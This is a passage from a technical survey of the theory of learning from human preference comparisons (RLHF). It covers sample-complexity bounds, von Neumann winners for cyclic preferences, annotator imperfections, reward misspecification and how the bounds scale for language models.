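episodes. Here m is the smallest margin by which the best action's win rate exceeds one half in any state. To define p, take for each state the highest probability with which any policy reaches it; p is the lowest of these numbers. The judge makes at most one comparison for every 2M episodes.

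This bound is instance-dependent: it contains properties of the particular process where other bounds contain ε. Let Δ be the smallest gap in expected reward between the best and second-best action in any state, and let trajectory rewards lie between 0 and D. Zhang and colleagues prove that a batch size of order D²/Δ² is enough for the best action to win most comparisons. In the example above, D²/Δ² is about 152, while seven runs are already enough. Using a batch size of this order changes the episode bound to

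H³SA³D² log(1/δ)/(Δ²p²).

Reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the bound by 100. If two actions tie exactly, the duel between them might never end. Zhang and colleagues assume that the best action is unique and note that a learner that knows Δ could stop such duels.

They conclude that RLHF is almost no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from polynomial factors in A and H. But the bound they cite for visible rewards is proportional to A/p, and theirs to A³/p². With five actions and a state that no policy reaches more than 1 per cent of the time, this difference alone makes their bound 2,500 times larger. Much of that effort goes into finding the exact best action in a rare state, where a learner that needed only an ε-optimal policy could often accept a mistake.

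## What can be guaranteed when no reward function explains the preferences?

BSAD never estimates a reward, but it still assumes that one action in each state beats each of the others more than half the time. Real preferences can violate this assumption. For example, a judge might prefer response A to B 80 per cent of the time, B to C 70 per cent of the time, and C to A 60 per cent of the time. No reward function can explain these preferences, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Without a reward function, "ε-optimal" is undefined, so the theorems need a different goal.

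Wang and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 experiments, in which people's preferences were intransitive in this way. Pooling the answers of consistent people can also produce a cycle. If a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

A developer can still fit a Bradley-Terry reward to such data, but the result depends on how often the judge compared each pair. In the first example, if the judge compares every pair equally often, maximum likelihood gives A the highest reward, so the greedy policy always answers A and loses to C 60 per cent of the time. If the judge compares A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, C gets the highest reward, although C loses to B 70 per cent of the time.

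### The von Neumann winner

In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) proposed looking for a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy. Earlier work on dueling bandits usually looked for a Condorcet winner, a single option that beats each of the others, but a set of options that beat one another in a cycle has no such winner.

We can show that a von Neumann winner exists using a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the player whose response the judge prefers wins. The rules are the same for both players, so by the minimax theorem each has a randomised policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. When both use such a policy, neither can gain by changing, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

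In the example, let the winner choose the three responses with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C. Against an opponent who always answers A, choosing C gains 0.1 over an even split and choosing B loses 0.3, so the policy ties if 0.1 p_C = 0.3 p_B. Against an opponent who always answers B, it ties if 0.3 p_A = 0.2 p_C. Since the probabilities add up to 1, p_A = 1/3, p_B = 1/6 and p_C = 1/2. This policy also ties with an opponent who always answers C.

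The duality gap measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium:

DGap(π_1, π_2) = max over π of P(π beats π_2) − min over π of P(π_1 beats π).

When both policies are the same, this equals twice the best opponent's win rate minus 1.

| Policy | Best opponent | Opponent's win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 60% | 0.20 |
| Always B | A | 80% | 0.60 |
| Always C | B | 70% | 0.40 |
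| Each a third of the time | A | 57% | 0.13 |
| A 1/3, B 1/6, C 1/2 | Any | 50% | 0 |

A policy is an ε-approximate winner if its gap is at most ε. At ε = 0.1, no other policy beats it more than 55 per cent of the time. Here ε measures a win probability, so these bounds are not directly comparable with the earlier bounds on reward.

When a reward function does explain the preferences, the von Neumann winner is the reward-optimal policy if transitions are deterministic or the link function is linear. With random transitions and a logistic link function, the two policies can differ. In the earlier example, the gamble has the higher average reward but wins only 48 per cent of comparisons, so the von Neumann winner takes the safe option.

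Social choice theorists call the von Neumann winner a maximal lottery. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 proof that it is the only solution satisfying two consistency conditions, one of which concerns near-duplicates. Suppose a language model can give response C in three wordings that the judge considers equally good. If every pair is compared equally often, a fitted Bradley-Terry reward now ranks B first, even though A beats B 80 per cent of the time. The von Neumann winner still chooses A a third of the time, B a sixth of the time, and one of the three wordings of C the other half of the time.

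### Two copies of the process

For a process with many steps, Wang and colleagues turn the search for a von Neumann winner into a two-player game in which each player controls an independent copy of the process. At the end, the first player receives a payoff equal to the probability that the judge prefers its trajectory, and the second player receives one minus that probability. At any equilibrium, both players' policies are von Neumann winners of the original process.

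Each player must see only its own copy of the process. Otherwise, a player could watch the opponent head for response A and reply with C, a strategy that can't be used as a policy in the original process. Standard algorithms for multi-step games let both players see the full state, so they do not apply directly.

### When only the final state matters

The game is easier to solve if the judge compares only the final states of the two runs. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a kitchen, where the judge compares the two kitchens afterwards. For the first player, each final state has a reward equal to its chance of beating the second player's final state. This reward changes as the second player learns, so algorithms that assume fixed rewards have no guarantee. Algorithms for adversarial Markov decision processes have guarantees that hold even if the rewards change arbitrarily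 between episodes, provided the transition probabilities stay the same.

The learner runs two such algorithms against each other, one per copy.

1. Each algorithm chooses a policy, and the learner runs both policies once.
2. The judge compares the two final states.
3. The algorithm whose run won receives a reward of 1 for its last action and the other receives 0. All earlier rewards are 0.
4. After K rounds, the output is a policy that picks one of the first algorithm's K policies at random and follows it to the end.

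The proof adds the regrets of the two algorithms. Suppose each has regret at most R over K rounds against the best fixed policy in hindsight. The first algorithm's average win rate is then within R/K of the best any policy could achieve against the second algorithm's mixture of policies, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Adding the two inequalities bounds the duality gap between the two mixtures by 2R/K. By symmetry, the gap of the first mixture against itself is at most 4R/K. The output has to be a mixture because the two algorithms may keep cycling through policies, so the last policy could be poor.

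With finitely many states, Wang and colleagues use an algorithm with regret of order √(S²AH³K), so they need about S²AH³/ε² pairs of runs and the same number of comparisons. For 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, this is 200 million. The earlier rate for visible rewards, HSA/ε² when an episode earns at most 1, gives only 100,000 for the same numbers. Part of this difference may arise because the regret bound allows a reward at every step, whereas this game has one only at the end. For linear processes, the best regret they cite grows as K^(6/7), and the resulting bound is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, or 10²⁸ for d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1. An algorithm with √K regret would restore the 1/ε² rate. The finite-state and linear versions both run efficiently.

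(If the states are finite, the learner can replace the mixture with a Markov policy by running it N more times and copying how often it takes each action in each state. These runs need no comparisons. The printed lemma gives N of order SA/ε², but its proof requires a further factor of H².)

The same idea works in a bandit. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, describes how Dudík and colleagues ran two copies of the bandit algorithm Exp4.P against each other. With n responses to one prompt, a standard algorithm for changing rewards has regret of order √(nK) after K comparisons, so about n/ε² comparisons are enough to find an ε-approximate winner. For 100,000 responses and ε = 0.1, this is 10 million comparisons, the same as the earlier dueling bandit figure. The learner does not have to estimate all of the roughly 5 billion separate win rates.

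A learner could also record the whole history in the state, so that any preference over trajectories depends only on the final state. But the number of states then grows exponentially with the horizon, and the bound grows with the square of the number of states.

### Preferences over whole trajectories

For the general case, Wang and colleagues adapt the optimistic likelihood method behind P-OMLE, replacing reward functions with preference functions. In each round, the learner first chooses the policy with the best worst-case win rate under the most favourable plausible pair of transition model and preference function. It then chooses the opponent that does best against this policy under the plausible pair that most favours the opponent. The judge compares one run of each policy. The learner again outputs a mixture of the policies it chose first in each round.

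If the learner needs no additional exploratory policies, the sample complexity is of order

d_P log|P|/ε² + d_M log|M|/ε²,

where M is the class of preference functions and d_M is its eluder dimension. The result also covers some problems in which the learner cannot observe the state fully, such as a robot whose sensors do not always reveal which room it is in. Wang and colleagues give no efficient way to do the optimistic planning.

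The earlier *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) also allows general classes of transition models and trajectory preferences. Its algorithm, PbOP, fits both by least squares. Like the algorithm of Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, it then runs the most uncertain pair of policies that could still be the best, but it defines "best" by win rate instead of reward. To learn transitions, PbOP predicts whichever function of the next state the plausible transition models disagree about most. Least-squares methods usually predict the next state's value, which is not defined without rewards.

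When transitions and preferences are linear in d_1 and d_2 features respectively, the regret after K rounds is of order d_1√(HK) + d_2√K. Reaching an average regret of ε therefore takes about (d_1²H + d_2²)/ε² rounds, or 110,000 for d_1 = d_2 = H = 10 and ε = 0.1. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches except for the factor √H. In the problems they use for the proof, each trajectory gets a pass or a fail and a pass is preferred, so a reward function explains the preferences. For a given number of features, allowing cyclic preferences therefore multiplies the regret by at most √H, apart from logarithms.

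Chen and colleagues assume that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. Wang and colleagues point out that such a policy always exists if randomised policies are allowed, and that it is then the von Neumann winner. PbOP's regret measures only how often the winner beats the policies the learner runs, so low regret does not by itself guarantee a small duality gap. In the three-response example, every response ties with the winner, so a learner that always answered B would have zero regret even though A beats B 80 per cent of the time.

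The bounds for both methods contain no explicit κ because they measure errors in win probability, but the eluder dimension in those bounds can still depend on κ. For a logistic function of d features, Chen and colleagues bound the eluder dimension by d times the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest slopes, up to a logarithmic factor. The squared ratio is about 1,400 when Bradley-Terry rewards differ by up to 5, and about 30 million when they differ by up to 10.

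Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PbOP is also computationally inefficient, and Wang and colleagues note that this is true even with finitely many states. To decide whether a policy could still be the best, the algorithm must check it against all the others, including those that depend on the whole history.

### Generalised bilinear preferences

A more specific model of intransitive preferences can make learning faster, at least in a bandit. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a contextual bandit, so their guarantees cover one step only. If φ_1 and φ_2 are the d features of two responses to the same prompt, the first wins with probability

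μ(φ_1ᵀ Θ φ_2),

where μ is a known link function. The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping the responses reverses the sign of φ_1ᵀΘφ_2. Its rank is at most 2r.

Preferences can form a cycle even when Θ has rank 2. For example, three responses with two features each can lie 120 degrees apart on a circle, with φ_1ᵀΘφ_2 equal to the sine of the angle from φ_1 to φ_2. With a logistic link function, each response beats the next one around the circle 70 per cent of the time. A linear reward also gives a Θ of rank 2 if one of the features is constant. With 100 features, restricting a skew-symmetric Θ to rank 2 reduces its degrees of freedom from 4,950 to 197.

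Lee and colleagues add a penalty to the game, so that each player loses β times a measure such as its policy's divergence from a reference policy. They prove that the duality gap of the equilibrium for an estimated Θ is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error, as in the quadratic-loss argument for rewards. If the opponent copied the learner's policy, first-order errors would cancel, because overestimating A against B means underestimating B against A by the same amount. The first-order effect is therefore at most proportional to the error times the distance between the two policies. An opponent can exploit the error only by moving away from the learner's policy, and the penalty lowers its payoff for doing so.

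This proof works for any strongly convex penalty (roughly, one whose curvature never falls below a fixed positive value), whereas earlier proofs of fast rates relied on the formula for the KL-regularised optimum. Lee and colleagues also avoid an exponential factor that appears in an earlier bound for greedy sampling in games. They give this factor as e^(9/β), which is about 8,100 at β = 1 and 10³⁹ at β = 0.1.

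In exchange, they assume that the learner has an exploration policy whose responses cover every feature direction. Let C_min be the average squared feature value in the least-covered direction. It is at most 1/d when feature vectors have length at most 1. Their first algorithm draws one response from the current equilibrium policy and the other from the exploration policy. Its regret over T rounds is of order

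κd⁴(log T)²/(βC_min),

and also at most of order d²√(κT/C_min) log T, which is the smaller bound when β is tiny. Only the first response counts towards this regret, so users may keep seeing poor second responses.

Unlike the first algorithm, a second one uses the low rank of Θ. It draws both responses from the exploration policy for a while, fits a low-rank Θ, and then plays the equilibrium of the fitted Θ for the remaining rounds. Its regret is of order κ√(rT/β)/C_min², ignoring a logarithmic factor, the only place d appears explicitly. This regret grows faster with T than the first algorithm's, but the learner needs no comparisons after it stops exploring. To reach a gap of ε, it needs on the order of κ²r/(βεC_min⁴) comparisons, versus κd⁴/(βεC_min) for the first algorithm.

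Under the best possible coverage, C_min = 1/d, the two bounds become κ²rd⁴/(βε) with low rank and κd⁵/(βε) without it. Low rank replaces one factor of d with r but adds a factor of κ. With d = 100, r = 1 and κ = 5.1, the low-rank algorithm needs about one-twentieth as many comparisons, which is still 2.6 trillion at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. If coverage is much worse, with C_min = 1/d², the advantage disappears because the low-rank bound contains the fourth power of 1/C_min.

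As with rewards, the 1/ε rate applies only to the regularised objective. Finding an ε-approximate von Neumann winner of the original game requires lowering β along with ε, which brings back the 1/ε² rate.

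## What do the proofs assume about people and computation, and do the bounds hold at realistic scale?

The theorems on cyclic preferences do not assume a reward function, but they still assume a judge with fixed preferences and independent answers. Most other theorems also assume a known link function, a reward class that contains the true reward function, fully observable states and unlimited computing power.

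### One reward, independent answers and a known link

The proofs need a single reward so that every answer is evidence about the same unknown numbers. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators think response B is better than A by 4, and the rest think it is worse by 1. On average B is better by 0.5, but it wins only 48 per cent of comparisons, so a fitted Bradley-Terry reward ranks A first. In the earlier gamble, which had the same numbers, the learner could correct this mistake by looking at each run's outcome, but here it cannot see which kind of annotator answered. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues more generally that pooled answers do not give a neutral "human preference", because the fitted score depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function.

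*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise answers cannot reveal the mix of annotators, whereas rankings of three or more responses can. Suppose half of one group ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second group, all six rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both groups, but B is always in the middle in the first group and only a third of the time in the second. Recording which annotator gave each answer would also distinguish the two groups.

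Errors average out when answers are independent. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.01, a million of them give less information than 100 independent ones, but the worked example for the preference-to-reward interface requires 260,000 independent answers per question.

The learner uses the link function to turn win rates into reward differences, so small departures from it can matter. An annotator who presses the wrong button 1 per cent of the time chooses any option at most 99 per cent of the time, however much better it is. A learner that assumes the Bradley-Terry model will estimate any reward difference as at most 4.6, even if the true difference is 10.

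The judge may also respond to something other than total reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares two models of preference using human subjects. In the partial return model, people prefer the run with the higher total reward, while in the regret model they prefer the run whose decisions fell less short of the best ones. Suppose one parcel robot turned right and found the locked door, while another turned left and earned 0.6 in the storeroom. Under the partial return model, the judge prefers the storeroom run with probability 65 per cent. Under the regret model, the judge prefers the unlucky run with probability 55 per cent, because turning right was the better decision.

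If the judge follows the regret model but the learner fits total rewards, the learner recovers the advantage function, which still leads to the best policy. The mismatch causes an error if the developer reuses the fitted reward after the building changes. For example, if only half of right turns now reach the desk, turning left is better (0.6 against 0.5), but the fitted reward still favours turning right.

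In the experiments, teaching subjects one of the models moved their preferences towards it, so annotators' instructions partly determine which model fits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation that often works well. Neither source measures how many more comparisons a learner needs when the model fits imperfectly.

### Several imperfect sources

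*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) allows the answers to deviate from the true reward by a limited amount. In each of K episodes, M sources, which can be annotators or automatic raters, compare the learner's run with a run of a fixed reference policy. For each source, the gaps between its probability of preferring the learner's run and an ideal judge's probability may total at most ω over all episodes. An average gap of one percentage point over 10,000 episodes gives ω = 100. Regret here means lost probability of beating the reference policy, so it is not directly comparable with regret in reward.

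They prove that no learner can guarantee regret below order

max(√(K/M), ω).

The √(K/M) term comes from ordinary noise, and collecting M independent answers per episode reduces it. For the ω term, suppose one option beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and another with probability 1/2. If every source answers by coin flip, each stays within its budget, but the answers don't show which option is better. The learner picks the worse option about half the time and loses about ω/2 in total. Adding sources does not help, because their answers are coin flips too.

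When the transitions are known and the reward is linear in d features, the RL-MSIP algorithm has regret of order d√(K/M) + dω. With K = 10,000 and ω = 100, going from one source to a hundred reduces √(K/M) + ω only from 200 to 110. Unknown transitions add a term of order H√(d_P³K), where d_P is the number of transition features. Extra sources do not reduce this term, because they all judge the same run. For d = d_P = H = 10, it is about 32 times d√(K/M) even with a single source. The paper's abstract gives the rate as √(K/M) + ω, without the term for unknown transitions.

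Ignoring the imperfections can make regret much larger. Shi and colleagues give an example where an optimistic learner that pools all the answers equally has regret of order ω√K. With K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 10, that is 1,000, compared with 60 for √(K/M) + ω. The bias in the answers carries over into the pooled estimate, and the learner's confidence set, which allows only for noise, can exclude the truth. RL-MSIP gives less weight to answers about pairs on which the plausible rewards differ most, because a biased answer there would move the estimate furthest. It needs an upper limit on ω, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee if that limit is too low.

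The budget ω has to hold whatever policies the learner runs. An annotator with a stable bias of two percentage points on some pair repeats that error every time the pair comes up, so ω can grow in proportion to K, and the average regret is not guaranteed to shrink. The theorem is therefore better suited to errors that fade, such as those of annotators still learning the guidelines, than to lasting differences in taste. It still assumes a known link function and independent answers.

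### A reward class that is too simple

Pessimism and optimism rely on realizability, which keeps the true reward among the candidates that the learner considers plausible. Suppose answers of 100, 200 and 400 words have true rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0, but every candidate reward is proportional to length. If people compare only 100-word answers with 200-word answers, one candidate fits perfectly and predicts a reward of 2 for 400 words. The greedy policy then chooses 400-word answers, the worst of the three. Adding an equal number of comparisons between 200-word and 400-word answers makes the fitted slope negative, so the policy switches to 100 words, and no amount of data would lead it to choose 200.

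When the policy class contains the optimal policy for the fitted reward, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* bounds the regularised shortfall by the largest error in any reward difference. That error is 2 for the first fit, because the true reward is 1 higher for 200 words than for 400, while the fitted reward is 1 lower.

Training on a wrong reward can also leave the policy worse than it started. Suppose the reference policy picks the three lengths with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which gives an average true reward of 0.675. Optimising the first fitted reward with β = 0.5 lowers the average to 0.39, even though that reward predicted the training comparisons perfectly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable outputs.

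The damage is smaller if some candidate reward is close to the true reward everywhere. If a candidate is never wrong by more than ζ, the earlier formula for regularised loss implies that its optimal policy falls short by at most ζ²/(2β). With ζ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this is 0.0125. But the learner still has to find such a candidate. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, bound the regret of an optimistic learner that includes ζ in its exploration bonus. The learner receives numerical rewards instead of comparisons and has to know ζ in advance. For problems with many steps, the theorem also assumes that the learner's confidence bounds are valid.

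### States the learner cannot fully observe

A user who writes "ok" may have understood an explanation or given up on it. The message alone doesn't show which, but the earlier conversation may help. In a partially observed process, the learner can keep a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state given the history so far, and use it in place of the state when fitting the reward.

To compute beliefs, the learner needs a model of the transitions and observations, and errors in that model enter at every step. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, bound the expected belief error by c/(1 − α), where c is the error that one step adds and

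α = (1 − u)(4 − 3v).

Here u is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of two hidden states, and v is the same quantity for their observation distributions. The bound holds only if α is below 1. With u = 0.5 and v = 0.8, α is 0.8, so the accumulated error is at most five times the error of one step.

This condition excludes some cases that motivate the work, such as users with hidden goals. If a goal stays fixed throughout a conversation, two users with different goals have no next states in common, so u = 0 and α is at least 1. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition is conservative when transitions are nearly deterministic.

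Their bound on the reward error has a sampling term that falls as 1/√N with the number of comparisons N, plus terms of order √ε_b, where ε_b bounds the average belief error. More comparisons therefore do not make up for a poor model of the hidden states. The sampling term and one of the belief terms also contain κ, which again grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The bound ε_b on the belief error stays positive even when the learned model is exact and the true error is zero, so what remains comes from the proof technique. With 100 steps, 1,000 comparisons, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this remainder is 0.71, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1.

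### What the algorithms would have to compute

Many of the proofs assume that the learner can solve any optimisation problem, however much computation it takes. Wu and Sun explain that this matters even with finitely many states, because trajectory comparisons do not determine the reward at each step. The learner therefore has to keep every reward function that fits the totals, and searching this set takes time at least exponential in the length of the episode.

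Pessimism can be easier to compute than exploration. Suppose there are finitely many states, the transitions are known, and the reward is a sum over steps that is linear in known features. The average feature vectors of all policies then form a convex shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The pessimistic score, an estimated value minus a penalty, is concave over this shape, so every local maximum is global and standard convex optimisation can find it. An exploring learner instead maximises uncertainty, which is convex, so the maximum lies at a corner, and there are usually far too many corners to check.

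Outside this special case, pessimism can also be computationally hard, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge for FREEHAND. RL-MSIP has a related problem because its exploration bonus depends on the whole trajectory. Planning with such a bonus may require tracking complete histories, and 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps give 10²⁰ of them.

Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI does run in polynomial time, but its comparison bound contains d⁵ where REGIME's contains d². With 10 features, that difference is a factor of 1,000. Nobody has shown that an efficient algorithm must have this larger dependence on d, so better proofs or algorithms may reduce it. For neural networks, even maximum likelihood is a non-convex problem, so training may not find the optimum that the theorems assume.

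### The same bound for a robot and a language model

The pessimistic bound of Zhu and colleagues is among the simplest to evaluate. Setting its unspecified constant to 1, it requires

n = κ²Λ²(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

comparisons, where Λ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. The table uses δ = 0.05 and Λ = 1, and assumes known transitions, a correct linear reward and independent Bradley-Terry answers. In each column, ε is a tenth of the largest possible reward.

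| | Small control task | Language model, reward of 0 to 1 per token | Language model, reward of 0 to 1 per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, H | 3 | 500 | 500 |
| Largest total reward | 3 | 500 | 1 |
| Features, d | 4 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Target, ε | 0.3 | 50 | 0.1 |
| κ | 22 | 10²¹⁷ | 5.1 |
| Comparisons, n | 38,000 | 3 × 10⁴³⁴ | 11 million |

A developer could collect 38,000 comparisons, since InstructGPT's training used about 30,000 instances of human feedback, according to Wu and Sun. A bound of 3 × 10⁴³⁴ is useless. Almost all of it comes from κ², which the other factors together multiply by only 1.6. The exponential disappears in the last column, where the reward of an equally long response stays between 0 and 1.

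The remaining 11 million is still about 350 times the size of InstructGPT's dataset, mainly because of the 4,096 features. If 10 features were enough to describe the reward, the formula would give 34,000. The result therefore depends heavily on how many features are needed in practice, which nobody knows.

### Why a large bound does not mean that practice must fail

An upper bound covers only one algorithm, and another may need far less data. For a reward range of 500, the factor R_max⁷ in the SE-POPO theorem is 8 × 10¹⁸, while κ² is about 10⁴³⁴. Lower bounds apply to every algorithm, but usually only on the hardest problems in the class. For example, the gamble that made exponentially many comparisons unavoidable depended on random transitions, which ordinary text generation does not have.

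The bound also treats every comparison as if it fell on the flattest part of the link function. If most pairs that people compare differ in reward by about 1, most answers are as informative as they would be with κ = 5.1, even if some pairs in the class differ by 500.

Many real problems may also have clear winners. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) studies a class of problems where a policy's regret cannot be positive but arbitrarily small. It proves that a greedy learner's total regret then stays below

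Δ_max [1 + ⌈log(2N)/c⌉ + 1/(e^c − 1)]

however many rounds it plays. Here Δ_max is the largest loss in one round, N measures the size of the reward class, and c is the rate at which the data rule out wrong rewards. With N equal to a million and c = 0.01, the total is about 1,550 times the largest loss in one round. But c could be far smaller when the KL penalty is weak, because the learner may then rarely try some responses.

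Developers often need only a policy that improves on their current one. If the new policy wins 55 per cent of the time, 400 independent comparisons are enough to detect the improvement, regardless of κ, the number of features or how the developer found the policy. This test does not measure how far the policy is from the best one, which is what the much larger bounds are for.
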